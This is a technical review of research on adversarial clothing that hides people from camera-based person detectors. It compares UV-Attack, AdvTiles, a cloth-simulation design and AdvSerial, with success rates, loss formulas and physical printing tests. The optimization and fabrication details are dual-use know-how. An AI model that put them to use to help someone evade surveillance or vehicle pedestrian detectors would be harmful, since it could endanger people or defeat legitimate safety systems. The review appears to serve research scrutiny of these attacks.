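For the main digital test, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 poses from the mixture and rendered five people in them with varying cameras, lights and backgrounds. They also applied older designs to the same movable people. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) against Fast R-CNN at two thresholds for intersection over union (IoU):

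| Pattern | ASR at IoU 0.5 | ASR at IoU 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| UV-Attack, sampled poses | 92.75% | 85.80% |
| UV-Attack, poses from a video only | 85.60% | 82.50% |
| Image generator, one fixed pose | 25.50% | 25.40% |
| AdvCaT | 28.50% | 25.50% |
| AdvTexture | 17.90% | 6.75% |
| Cardboard patch | 16.40% | 16.20% |

(Fast R-CNN is the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. The paper uses both names, apparently for the same detector.)

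The method in the third row also uses an image generator but keeps the body in one pose. Its score is close to AdvCaT's, which suggests that most of UV-Attack's advantage comes from the poses, not the generator. Poses taken from a video provide most of the improvement. Sampling from the mixture adds seven points at the higher IoU threshold but only about three at the lower one.

A separate test without pose sampling supports this. On a body in a fixed pose, AdvCaT and UV-Attack were almost equally effective, reaching 97.20% and 98.36% at an IoU threshold of 0.1. With varied poses, AdvCaT fell to 25.50% and UV-Attack only to 85.80%. However, Li and colleagues had re-created AdvCaT on their own body model, and differences from the original method may explain some of its drop.

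The 1,000 test poses are "unseen" only in a weak sense, because they come from the same mixture as the 30,000 used in the optimization. A harder test used five motion sequences that the optimization hadn't included. UV-Attack averaged 79% on these, and *DAP*'s patch, designed for creases, averaged 38%. Changing the person had a larger effect. When Li and colleagues optimized a pattern on one person's model and tested it on another's, the ASR dropped by 20% to 35%, which they attribute to differences in body shape and how people move.

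The 49.5% that the abstract reports for YOLOv8 comes from the fixed-pose test. Li and colleagues optimized the pattern against Fast R-CNN, without access to YOLOv8. AdvCaT reached 25.25% under the same conditions. Neither number measures how well the patterns transfer when the wearer moves.

### UV-Attack on real clothes

For the physical test, Li and colleagues filmed five people to build their models, adapted a pattern from the digital experiments, and had it made into long-sleeved shirts and trousers. In a digital test against the R-CNN detector, extending the pattern from the upper body to the arms and thighs raised the attack success rate from 23.26% to 84.35%.

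Li and colleagues filmed the clothes in a hallway, on a lawn and in a library, using an iPhone 13 at 30 frames per second for about a minute (roughly 1,800 frames) per scene. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the attack success rate against Faster R-CNN was 84% in the hallway, 83% on the lawn and 80% in the library. In a comparison of detectors, the rate was 82% on Fast R-CNN, 78% on Mask R-CNN and 65% on Deformable DETR, although they had optimized the pattern only against Fast R-CNN.

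Another test used 100 frames from each of six videos, covering various poses and distances of one to five metres. Success rates were higher, at 92% to 98%, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its summary figure for people moving freely is 85%, against 25% for AdvCaT, but it doesn't describe how the AdvCaT clothes were made or filmed for that comparison.

These videos contain more movement than the slow turns used to test AdvTexture and AdvCaT, and they show real fabric folding naturally. The results are therefore good evidence that the clothes tolerate ordinary movement, but weaker evidence about why. Li and colleagues didn't print an outfit with a pattern optimized in a single pose, so they showed the large benefit of pose sampling only in the digital test. They also don't break the physical results down by pose or say how loosely the clothes fitted.

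### AdvTiles on a frozen body

AdvTiles represents the body as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour in 3D space, a technique called Gaussian splatting. Wang, Long and colleagues fixed the position, shape and opacity of every blob and optimized only the colours on the T-shirt and trousers, so the body never moves and its clothes never crease. Unlike AdvCaT, AdvTiles does not randomly warp the cloth.

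The view, the size of the figure, the lighting and the background vary. The team started with 912 street photographs and used an image-editing model to produce sunny, rainy, dusk and night versions of each. They used 2,432 of the resulting 3,648 images for the optimization and the rest for testing.

The camouflage is a mosaic of tiles. Each of the 76 tiles measures 64 × 64 pixels and contains patches of a few camouflage colours. Gradient descent can move and enlarge the patches within a tile and make their outlines sharper or more jagged. It also selects which tile goes in each place on the garment. The tiles' edges have labels, like dominoes, and the objective favours neighbours whose labels match, so that the colours continue from one tile to the next.

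The software picks the tile for each position with the same kind of noisy draw that AdvCaT uses for colours. The detector receives only the chosen tile, never a blend that the printer couldn't produce, but the software computes the gradient as though it had blended all the tiles by their probabilities.

### Distance, angle and a full turn

AdvTiles reached 97.5% against YOLOv5 in the main digital test. In a further digital test, its effect depended much more on distance than on direction:

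| Distance | AdvTiles | Lead over random camouflage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 79.1 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 70.4 |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 62.9 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 41.7 |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 28.6 |

The pattern's lead shrinks steadily with distance, even between three and six metres, where the ASR hardly changes. The detector misses more people in any camouflage as they appear smaller, so the ASR understates the pattern's decline.

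Success rates at the six horizontal angles ranged from 95.2% to 99.7%, with the lowest at 135 degrees, diagonally behind the figure. Raising the camera from 5 to 30 degrees lowered the rate from 98.8% to 88.9%.

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much it helps to vary the figure's size. They designed clothes to evade drones, using the same kind of movable body as UV-Attack, and rendered it at four sizes. Without this variation, the digital ASR against Faster R-CNN fell from 93.02% to 58.96%, so a pattern optimized for many poses can still fail at an unfamiliar size. This may be one reason UV-Attack reached only 43.28% in their tests, about half of the 85.80% that Li and colleagues had measured at the same thresholds, although Yan and colleagues were testing a competitor's design. They also filmed one person in printed clothes from a drone while posture, angle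 and distance all changed, but they report only one rate per detector for the whole sequence, so the effects of the three can't be separated.

Wang, Long and colleagues tested AdvTiles physically by filming people indoors and outdoors in AdvTiles, AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage. Over a full turn, the AdvTiles clothes had an ASR above 90% at most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. They show these results as a curve and don't state in the main text how many wearers or frames they used, or whether the wearers did anything besides turn.

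### Whether turning and folding are separate problems

A pattern developed on a body with rigid clothes works surprisingly well on fabric, possibly because the effects of viewing angle and folding are largely separate. Turning changes which part of the garment the camera sees, and a rigid figure rendered from all sides reproduces that well. Folding changes the pattern locally. If many small areas each help hide the wearer, a few folds may remove some of them but leave enough for the pattern to work.

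Wang, Long and colleagues similarly argue that their tiles should preserve local features when cloth deforms or is partly covered, but they don't test either case. Small elements don't guarantee that a pattern will work when partly covered. AdvTexture has a short repeat and still lost most of its effect when Cheng and colleagues covered parts of it.

The AdvCaT experiments are harder to reconcile with this explanation, because the outfit optimized without mesh distortions reached only 19% on people who only turned slowly. If a rigid body were enough for turning in general, that outfit should have done much better. AdvTiles may tolerate small misplacements of the print better than AdvCaT does, or its more varied sizes and lighting may have made the pattern more robust overall. Testing printed AdvTiles clothes optimized with and without simulated distortions would help settle this, but nobody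 has done so.

The other explanation is that the clothes folded little during the test. When someone turns on the spot, their T-shirt and trousers keep roughly the shape they have on a standing model, with mostly shallow creases and no arm across the chest for long. This seems to me the more likely explanation for most of the result, but the published description is too brief to confirm it.

Pose is a separate problem from turning and folding. Raising an arm rearranges the pattern even on skin-tight clothes. In UV-Attack's digital test, which had no realistic folds, the two patterns optimized in a fixed pose reached only about 25% once the limbs moved. A good result over a full turn is therefore weak evidence that the clothes will hide someone who sits down or reaches for a shelf. Researchers could test this by filming the same AdvTiles clothes through a full turn while the wearer stands,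 then walks, then reaches.

A second design based on a fixed body lost more of its effect on real people. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the 3D person and clothes from AdvCaT to design an outfit against paired visible and heat-sensing cameras. Averaged over angles, distances and scenes, its ASR was 99.6% in digital tests and 71.0% in physical ones. The outfit combines printed fabric with squares of aluminium film, so its materials may explain part of the loss.

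### Results on newer detectors

Most of the evidence on recent detectors comes from digital tests. Wang, Long and colleagues included YOLOv13 and YOLO26 among their ten detectors and report an average ASR of 86.2%, probably for textures tested on the detectors they were optimized against. They give no separate figure for YOLOv13 in the text. Transfer varied widely, with a texture optimized against YOLOv8 reaching 97.2% on FCOS, 75.8% on YOLOv5 and 63.2% on YOLO26.

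Which detector a pattern is optimized against can matter more than how similar that detector is to the target. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a pattern optimized against Faster R-CNN reached 56.34% on YOLOv9, while one optimized against YOLOv8 reached only 13.64%. UV-Attack's pattern for Fast R-CNN reached about 60% on ViTDet, a transformer-based detector, but did much worse on a version of Co-DETR, the most accurate detector in Li and colleagues' comparison, which used a person who didn't move.

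*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports a broader comparison of recent YOLO models. The researchers optimized camouflage against YOLOv10 and filled the clothing areas of rendered people with it, without simulating how a garment deforms. Across versions of YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, the patterns lowered average precision (AP, on a scale from 0 to 1) by a mean of about 0.37 compared with random patterns of the same colours. The drop ranged from 0.18 for a large version of YOLOv9 to 0.51 for a small version of YOLOv10, and was 0.27 for the smallest YOLOv12. Newer models weren't consistently more robust. The smallest models detected fewer people in random patterns, so their AP had less room to fall.

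Optimizing against several detectors at once may help more than choosing the right one. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that clothes optimized against YOLOv9 alone had a digital ASR of 50.28% on YOLOv11, compared with 76.01% for clothes optimized against YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR together. These clothes target heat-sensing cameras, so the improvement may differ in size for printed colours.

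## Clothes designed with a physical simulation of cloth

Zhou and colleagues simulated how a shirt and trousers fold and move on a walking figure, and optimized the pattern over the whole walk. The designs described so far modeled folds with random warps or warps measured on film, or used clothes that didn't fold at all. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often the printed clothes kept a wearer undetected in every frame of a video.

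### What a cloth simulation computes

A cloth simulation gives every corner of the garment's mesh a mass and works out where all the corners will be in the next frame. It does this by looking for the positions with the lowest total energy. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator called HOOD. In *HOOD*, Grigorev, Thomaszewski and colleagues (2022) build the total from six terms:

| Term | What raises the energy |
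|---|---|
| Stretching | A triangle of cloth changes its size or shape |
| Bending | The angle between neighbouring triangles changes |
| Gravity | A corner is higher up |
| Collision | A corner comes too close to the body or goes inside it |
| Friction | A corner slides over the body |
| Inertia | A corner leaves the path it would follow if no force acted on it |

Four numbers describe the fabric. Two, μ and λ, set its resistance to stretching and to changes in area. A third sets its resistance to bending, and the fourth is its density, which determines its weight. Sharp folds take a lot of energy in a fabric that resists bending, so denim forms a few broad folds while chiffon forms many small ones.

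A single corner is enough to show how the terms compete. Suppose it has a mass m of 1 gram and is at rest, and the next frame is h = 1/30 of a second away. If x is its vertical movement, inertia and gravity give

$$E(x) = \frac{m}{2h^2}x^2 + mgx$$

which is lowest at x = −gh², or about 11 millimetres down. (The true distance is half that. The method accepts such errors in exchange for stability.) Now attach the corner to a fixed point by a thread that is just taut, with a stiffness k of 8.1 newtons per metre. Stretching the thread adds kx²/2, and the minimum moves to

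$$x = -\frac{mg}{m/h^2 + k} = -\frac{0.00981}{0.9 + 8.1} \approx -0.0011 \text{ m}$$

The corner now drops only about 1 millimetre. In a garment, each corner hangs from several others that are also moving, so a simulator has to find thousands of positions at once.

The body affects the energy mainly through the collision term, which is max(ε − d, 0)³ for a corner at distance d from the skin, with d negative inside the body. If the margin ε were 2 millimetres, a corner 1 millimetre outside the skin would add 1 to the sum, and a corner 1 millimetre inside it would add 27. The cloth can therefore rest close to the skin, but the energy rises steeply if the cloth sinks into the body.

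### How HOOD predicts the next frame

A conventional simulator is slow because it solves this problem from scratch for every frame. Truong, Tran and Huang (2026), in *Explicit Frictional Contact Modeling in Neural Garment Simulation*, timed one such solver at 481 milliseconds per frame, while a neural network of HOOD's type took about 50 milliseconds. This speedup greatly benefits an optimization that needs thousands of simulated walks.

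HOOD's network takes the current position and velocity of every corner in the cloth mesh, along with the fabric's properties, and predicts each corner's acceleration. It passes information along the edges of the mesh and between the cloth and nearby points on the body. With 15 rounds of passing on a single mesh, a tug on one corner can affect only corners up to 15 edges away. A tug on real fabric travels through the garment almost at once, and simulated clothes look rubbery without that reach. Grigorev and colleagues therefore add coarser versions of the mesh with longer edges, which extend the reach to 48 edges for about the same amount of computation.

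The network learns without examples of moving cloth. It predicts the cloth's next positions, the software computes their total energy, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to lower that energy. The training used 52 recorded body movements, random body shapes and fabric properties, and six kinds of garment, including a shirt and trousers. In training, the network predicted at most five frames ahead, but it later ran for 3,000 frames without becoming unstable.

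### From product photographs to a walking figure

Zhou and colleagues start with photographs of a patterned shirt, trousers and hat from online shops. Software transfers each photograph to the garment's UV map, reduces it to six colours and places up to 600 control points for each colour. The same soft Voronoi method as in AdvCaT lets the colours spread and shrink as the points move. Before the optimization begins, the software converts every colour to the printer's inks and back so that only printable colours remain.

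The walk is built from nine key poses of a standard-size male body. The software interpolates the joint angles to add 12 frames between each pose and the next, including from the last pose back to the first. With one extra frame to anchor the loop, this gives 9 × 12 + 1 = 109 frames. Every simulated walk therefore has the same gait on the same body, whereas UV-Attack used far more varied poses.

HOOD moves the shirt and trousers along with the body. The hat is a rigid dome. For each walk, the software draws new fabric properties:

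| Property | Lowest value | Highest value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch resistance (μ) | 15,909 | 63,636 | 4 |
| Area preservation (λ) | 3,535 | 93,334 | 26 |
| Bending resistance | 0.0000000637 | 0.00131 | about 20,000 |
| Density | 0.0434 | 0.7 | 16 |

The very wide range for bending is less extreme than it looks, because bending most fabrics takes so little energy that even large relative differences are small in absolute terms. If the densities are in kilograms per square metre, they cover fabrics from very light chiffon to cloth heavier than most denim.

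Zhou and colleagues also pin the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband to the body so that they can't drift during a long walk. Grigorev and colleagues had already pinned the belt of a pair of trousers, which would otherwise slide down. Unlike a waistband, a real neckline and shoulder seams shift when the wearer lifts an arm, but pinning them probably does little harm when the wearer walks with their arms down.

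A differentiable renderer then draws the figure walking forward at about 1 metre per second in front of a photograph. The camera is fixed 4 metres away, in any horizontal direction and at a random angle of 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal. This view is much steeper than those used to design AdvTexture and AdvCaT, and resembles the view from a nearby ceiling or lamp post.

YOLOv3 processes the frames, and gradient descent moves the control points. The simulator can't contribute to the gradient because the colours don't affect how the cloth moves, although Zhou and colleagues describe the gradient as passing through both the simulator and the renderer. The simulator supplies realistic shapes, just as the checkerboard videos supplied warps for the adversarial T-shirt.

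### Giving more weight to the worst frames

The loss L for a single frame is the detector's confidence in the box that overlaps the wearer most, as in AdvCaT. Averaging it over the walk would let many good frames make up for a few bad ones. Zhou and colleagues use a weighted sum in which frames with a higher loss count for more:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t L(x_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\gamma L(x_t)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{\gamma L(x_k)}}$$

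Here x_t is frame t, T is the number of frames, and γ determines how strongly the weights favour the worst frames. Zhou and colleagues call γ the temperature and set it to 2.

Suppose a walk has three frames with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The exponentials are e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 for each of the first two frames and e^1.6 ≈ 4.95 for the third, which sum to 7.40. The third frame, where the wearer is most visible, therefore gets a weight of about 0.67, and the other two get about 0.17 each. The walk's loss is 0.57 instead of the plain average of 0.33. The optimization treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, so an improvement in the third frame counts about four times as much as the same improvement in either other frame.

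The effect is milder in a longer walk. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, no frame can outweigh another by more than a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. If the detector's confidence were 1 in one frame out of 109 and 0 in the rest, that frame would get only 6% of the weight. A higher γ would focus the optimization more on frames where the detector's confidence is high.

The loss also ignores the order of the frames. Shuffling them would change neither the weights nor the sum, so the loss is the same whether the detections come in one long run or several short ones. The sequence matters only because it determines which frames are weighted relative to one another, and because the simulator needs continuous movement to compute the folds.

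### Frame-level and whole-video evasion

Zhou and colleagues report three measures:

- **Frame-level evasion** (their "SeqASR") is the share of a video's frames in which the detector misses the wearer, averaged over all videos. A frame counts as a miss if the confidence is below 0.3 or the IoU is below 0.1.
- **Worst-case confidence** ("CVaR", for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance) is the detector's average confidence in the 10% of frames where it is most confident, again averaged over all videos. A lower value means a stronger attack.
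- **Whole-video evasion** (the "non-detection rate", or NDR) is the share of videos in which the detector doesn't find the wearer in any frame.

The first and third measures can differ widely. For example, if the detector misses the wearer in every frame of one 100-frame video and in 90 frames of another, frame-level evasion is 95% and whole-video evasion is 50%. If it misses the wearer in 95 frames of each, frame-level evasion is still 95%, but whole-video evasion is zero. Whole-video evasion also depends on the length of the videos, since a longer one gives the detector more chances to find the wearer.

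The printed definition of whole-video evasion is stricter. It requires both that the highest confidence in the video be below 0.3 and that the highest IoU be below 0.1, whereas a single frame has to meet only one of these conditions. Under this formula, one very faint box in the right place would make the video fail even if every frame passed. Zhou and colleagues' explanation suggests that they meant the same rule for frames and videos, but if they applied the formula as printed, their whole-video figures are lower than that rule would give.

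### Results on YOLOv3

The digital comparison used 2,160 synthetic videos. According to the paper's supplement, a single test uses 432 videos, one for each combination of four camera elevations, 36 horizontal directions and three backgrounds. The total therefore probably covers five designs, the new one and four older ones. Each video has 218 frames, enough for two rounds of the walk.

For the physical test, Zhou and colleagues printed the pattern on polyester, had the shirt and trousers sewn, and transferred the hat's pattern onto a blank white hat. They filmed 200 clips according to the main text, but 192 according to the supplement, with 48 for the complete design and 48 for each of three reduced versions. Each clip lasts about three seconds (180 frames). They filmed half of the clips indoors and placed the camera 2.5 to 3 metres above the ground. They don't say how many people wore the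 clothes.

| Measure | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-level evasion | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| Worst-case confidence | 22.0% | 51.6% |
| Whole-video evasion | 73.6% | 39.6% |

On real fabric, the detector missed the wearer in most frames, but it missed them in every frame of only 19 of the 48 clips (39.6%). With so few clips, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 27% to 54%.

Apparently 19 clips had no detections, so all the detections came from the other 29. In those clips, the detector found the wearer in about 23% of frames, or roughly 0.7 seconds out of three. The same calculation for the digital videos gives about 20%. Real clothes therefore failed more often than simulated ones, but in the clips where they failed, the detector found the wearer in only a slightly larger share of frames.

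Neither test included ordinary clothes, which matters because people look unusual from steep angles and a detector may miss many of them whatever they wear. Even the weakest of the older patterns compared rose from 7.3% at 40 degrees to 52.5% at 70 degrees, which suggests that the angle accounted for much of the effect. The new design was weakest at 40 degrees, with 87.2%, and reached 95.7% to 97.3% at 50, 60 and 70 degrees. The physical clips had a nominal angle of 55 to 75 degrees, so they largely left out the less favourable views. Zhou and colleagues tested nothing below 40 degrees, either digitally or physically.

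Digital frame-level evasion depended only moderately on the IoU threshold. It was 87.3% at a threshold of 0.01, where almost any box that overlaps the wearer counts as a detection, and 96.3% at 0.5.

The clothes also worked against detectors that the optimization hadn't used, though less reliably once they were real:

| Detector | Digital frames evaded | Physical frames evaded |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 94.7% | 86.2% |
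| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% |

The score for Deformable DETR fell 28 points between the two tests. Image resolution may partly explain the drop. This detector takes 1333 × 800 pixel images, but the synthetic videos were only 416 × 416 and were enlarged, which adds no detail. The real videos were 1920 × 1080, so they gave the detector much more detail. Without a baseline for each detector, however, it is hard to tell how much of any of these scores is due to the pattern.

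### Removing the hat, the weighting and the simulation

The three reduced versions of the outfit give the best evidence about which parts of the method matter:

| Version | Frames evaded, digital | Frames evaded, physical | Whole videos, digital | Whole videos, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.7% | 86.2% | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| No hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| No sequence-level optimization | 86.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 4.2% |
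| No cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 13.9% | 2.1% |

In the last column, the percentages for the reduced versions correspond to six, two and one of 48 clips. All three counts are clearly below the complete outfit's 19, but the differences among the three could be due to chance.

The hat adds about 24 points at the frame level, although it covers a small area and its simulated version never deforms. Zhou and colleagues suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to recognize a person. The head and shoulders also fill much more of the picture from 65 degrees above the horizontal than from eye level. The team didn't test a plain hat, so part of the benefit may come simply from hiding the wearer's hair and head shape.

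Without sequence-level optimization, the clothes evaded detection in more frames of real-world video than they did without the hat, but in fewer whole clips. The detector's worst-case confidence was also slightly higher, at 77.0% against 73.5%. These results would be expected if the weighting mainly reduces occasional failures to evade detection, but the effect is large for such mild weights. Zhou and colleagues say only that this version was optimized frame by frame, so they may have changed more than the weights.

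Removing the cloth simulation hurt performance the most. Frame-level evasion on real clothes fell by about 30 points, and only one clip had no detections. The physical test is again more informative than the digital one, since the digital test presumably uses the same simulator as the optimization.

Zhou and colleagues don't say what replaced the simulation in this comparison, which limits what the result shows. The clothes may have stayed in one rigid shape, which would look very wrong on moving legs, or they may have followed the body closely, without any folds. In either case, the comparison would show that a pattern for walking people needs some model of moving cloth, but not that the model has to be physical. Random distortions, which need no simulator, had already greatly improved AdvCaT. No experiment has yet replaced HOOD with such distortions in Zhou and colleagues' outfit while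 keeping everything else the same.

The table gives some evidence that the simulator is realistic. The version without cloth simulation scored almost the same in both tests, 58.3% and 56.6%. If the digital test used HOOD, a pattern optimized without realistic folds performed about as badly on simulated cloth as on real cloth. But ordinary clothes might score about the same from such steep angles, in which case the similar scores would be little evidence of the simulator's realism.

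### Denim, cotton and chiffon

Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of simulated fabric, with 432 videos for each. The clothes evaded detection in 91.0% of frames for denim, 90.1% for cotton and 92.2% for chiffon. They attribute this stability to the simulation, and write that older patterns become substantially less effective when the fabric changes.

The paper's results don't support the second claim. No older pattern varied by more than about four points across the three fabrics, and AdvCaT varied by only one. If patterns designed without cloth simulation are just as stable across fabrics, the simulation can't explain the stability. The test was also easy for the new design, because the three fabrics lie at the 10%, 50% and 90% points of the range used in the optimization.

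This makes the large loss without cloth simulation more puzzling. Fabric stiffness hardly affects detection, so the benefit of simulation must come from something that simulated denim and chiffon have in common. A plausible candidate is the way clothes hang away from the body and swing with each step. The real clothes can't settle the question because they were all polyester.

### Simulated folds and real ones

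Zhou and colleagues did not compare their simulated folds with filmed ones. They could have put a checkerboard on the polyester shirt, as Xu and colleagues did, and checked whether its squares moved as HOOD predicted. The evidence on HOOD's accuracy comes from its developers and other researchers.

Grigorev and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of animations and asked which garment looked and behaved more realistically. The viewers chose HOOD about as often as ARCSim, a conventional simulator. This is good evidence that HOOD's clothes look realistic, but a realistic-looking animation can still put the folds in the wrong places.

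*4D-DRESS* (2024) describes a stricter test. The researchers scanned people in real clothes with 106 cameras and compared the scans with several simulations of the same garments and movements. The simplest method, skinning, has no physics and moves each point of the garment with the nearest part of the body. The table gives the mean squared distance from the simulated surface to the real one plus the same quantity in the other direction, in square centimetres:

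| Garments | Skinning | HOOD | HOOD with fitted fabric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 2.17 | 2.67 | 1.31 |
| Lower | 1.77 | 2.07 | 0.92 |
| Dresses | 4.46 | 4.29 | 2.46 |
| Jackets and coats | 4.63 | 5.36 | 2.83 |

HOOD matched real shirts and trousers no better than a method without any physics. Its result for upper garments corresponds to a typical error of a little over a centimetre, which is wider than many creases. Adjusting the fabric properties to match the scans roughly halved the error measure, but the researchers fitted and tested on the same movements, so the improvement may be smaller on new movements.

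These results don't contradict the ablation, because an adversarial pattern needs a range of shapes that includes the ones real shirts take, not the exact folds of one shirt. HOOD with random fabric properties may provide that range even if each simulation is a centimetre off. Skinning can be closer on average, but it can't produce a wrinkle that wasn't already in the garment.

The distance measure also barely detects sliding, which matters for printed clothes. If a shirt slides 3 centimetres around the chest, its surface stays almost where it was, but the pattern is now in the wrong place. Small shifts of that kind weakened other full-coverage designs. How far a shirt slides depends on friction, which Grigorev and colleagues model with what they call "a very rough approximation".

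Truong and colleagues tested this weakness by retraining HOOD with several friction coefficients and comparing it with a conventional solver on 40 combinations of garment and movement. In the solver, raising the coefficient from 0 to 0.6 made the cloth slide less and increased the energy stored in stretched fabric by 31%. In HOOD, sliding hardly changed and the stretching energy rose by 3%. When a figure raised an arm, higher friction let the forearm carry the cuff upward in the solver, but HOOD's cuff moved the opposite way. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary friction, so their optimization covers little of the difference between a slippery lining and cotton on bare skin. The pinned seams limit sliding near the neck and waist, but not at the hem or on the sleeves.

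HOOD also doesn't compute contact between layers of cloth, so two layers of a deep fold can pass through each other, as can a shirt and the trousers beneath it. The renderer may then show part of the pattern that real fabric would hide. *ContourCraft* (Grigorev, Becherini and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor that handles such intersections much better, including those between garments. Nobody appears to have used it for adversarial clothing yet.

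## AdvSerial and FAB-Attack, with continuous movement, high cameras and motion blur

The loss that Zhou and colleagues used gives extra weight to the worst frames of a walk but does not account for their order. Huang and colleagues designed their AdvSerial clothes (July 2026) to evade elevated roadside cameras, using an optimization that favours long unbroken runs of missed detections. They also reported separate detection rates for six kinds of movement, showing which ones make the wearer detectable again.

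### Flat images, separate frames and continuous frames

The optimization has three branches. The first pastes the pattern onto people in 462 flat photographs from the Inria dataset, similar to the method used for the cardboard patch. The second renders a dressed 3D figure in separate frames from random viewpoints. The third renders eight consecutive frames of the figure moving. Backgrounds for the 3D branches come from 1,538 images from roadside cameras.

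To move the figure, Huang and colleagues use linear blend skinning, which attaches every corner of the mesh to the bones of a skeleton:

$$v' = \sum_j w_j\, T_j\, v$$

Here v is the corner's original position, T_j is the movement of bone j, and w_j is that bone's share of influence. Suppose a point at the elbow follows the upper arm and the forearm equally. If the upper arm stays still and the forearm's movement alone would shift the point 10 centimetres, the point moves 5 centimetres. The clothes bend with the limbs, and an arm can hide part of the chest, but the cloth forms no new wrinkles.

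Eight frames also cover little movement, since at 25 frames a second they last 0.32 seconds, about a third of a walking stride.

### A loss for unbroken runs

A detector either finds the wearer or doesn't, and gradient descent can't use such an abrupt result. Huang and colleagues replace it with a soft score for each frame:

$$\hat{S}_t = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\tau - O_t)\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

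O_t is the detector's confidence in frame t, τ is the detection threshold, and β sets how sharply the score changes there. With τ = 0.5 and β = 10, a confidence of 0.4 gives a score of 0.73 and a confidence of 0.6 gives 0.27. The loss is the weighted share of frames in which the attack fails:

$$L_{\text{serial}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t w_t \hat{S}_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \alpha^{T-t}\,(1 + \lambda r_t), \qquad r_t = \hat{S}_{t-1}\,(1 + r_{t-1})$$

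T is the number of frames, α and λ are fixed settings, and r₁ is 0. If every score is 0 or 1, r_t equals the number of consecutive misses just before frame t. With α and λ both set to 1, the weight is that number plus one, so a detection after five consecutive misses weighs six times as much as a detection in the first frame.

The table works this out for sequences of eight frames:

| Frames in which the detector finds the wearer | Weights of the eight frames | Loss |
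|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 1, 2, **3**, 1, 2, **3**, 1, 2 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 3, **4**, **1**, 1, 2, 3 | 5/17 ≈ 0.29 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, **8** | 8/36 ≈ 0.22 |
| 1 | **1**, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1/29 ≈ 0.03 |

In the first two rows the detector finds the wearer twice, so a plain average would give 0.25 for both. The new loss is lower when the two detections are adjacent, because the misses then form longer runs. The last two rows both contain a run of seven misses, but the loss is more than six times as high when the detection comes at the end. An α below 1 would widen this gap. Since the start of a clip is arbitrary, the difference has no obvious practical meaning, although it may partly average out over many clips.

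Huang and colleagues tested versions of the method with different parts removed, optimizing each version three times. On YOLOv5, the attack success rate (ASR) was 82.75% without quilting (their way of joining tiles), body movement or the serial loss. Adding only the serial loss raised it to 85.41%, and adding only body movement raised it to 84.25%. With all three, it was 89.85%. These gains are small, though larger than the variation between repeated optimizations. Because the comparison measured single frames, it doesn't establish that the serial loss achieves its purpose of lengthening the runs of consecutive frames in which the attack succeeds.

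### Why joining tiles can destroy a pattern

AdvSerial covers a garment with overlapping tiles of pattern, joined by quilting, a standard method for synthesizing textures. The tiles are 80 pixels wide and overlap by 25 pixels, and quilting cuts through each overlap along the path where the two tiles differ least. Laying the tiles edge to edge would leave visible borders. The cut makes the joins hard to see, but it removes an irregular strip from the edge of every tile.

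That strip can matter a lot. *AdvReal* (2025), by several of the same researchers, describes a patch for testing the detectors of self-driving cars. Its pattern still worked when tiled edge to edge but stopped working after quilting. Huang and colleagues think the pattern depends on a precise arrangement of pixels that draws the detector's attention to particular spots, and that the cut disturbs it. AdvSerial instead weakens the detector's response to the whole body, so they expect it to tolerate cuts better. Their example images fit this explanation, but they don't report a success rate for quilted AdvReal clothes.

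They also changed how the software chooses its path. Ordinary quilting minimizes the total colour difference e along the cut. AdvSerial minimizes

$$\sum (1 + \mu\,\hat{w})\,e$$

where ŵ measures how strongly the detector reacts to changes at each pixel and μ sets how much that counts. Suppose one path has a total difference of 2 but crosses a region with a sensitivity of 1, while another has a difference of 3 and crosses a region with a sensitivity of 0. With μ = 1, the first path costs 4 and the second costs 3, so the software takes the more visible join.

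Huang and colleagues present this as a way to guarantee a smaller jump in the detector's response at the worst point of a seam. The guarantee doesn't hold in general, since a path with a lower total can still have a larger jump at one point. Their measurements show smaller average jumps, 0.558 for AdvSerial against 0.727 for AdvReal and 0.857 for AdvTexture. AdvTexture's sheet has no internal joins, and Huang and colleagues attribute its high value to the places where the texture meets itself around the body. But a smooth seam is apparently not decisive, because AdvTexture was as effective as AdvSerial on people standing still.

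### Cameras above the street

In the main digital test, AdvSerial reached 89.71% against YOLOv2, compared with 40.00% for AdvTexture and 14.29% for random noise. The result was the same at every intersection over union (IoU) threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, so the detector was mostly failing to report the wearer rather than misplacing the box.

Results on other detectors are less consistent. In the same comparison, a pattern optimized against YOLOv2 reached 79.24% on Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.5. In a separate test of transfer between detectors, patterns optimized against YOLO models reached only 3.81% to 29.90% on Faster R-CNN. These two results seem incompatible. The YOLOv2 pattern had very little effect on the smallest YOLOv12 model, which still found 92.38% of the people.

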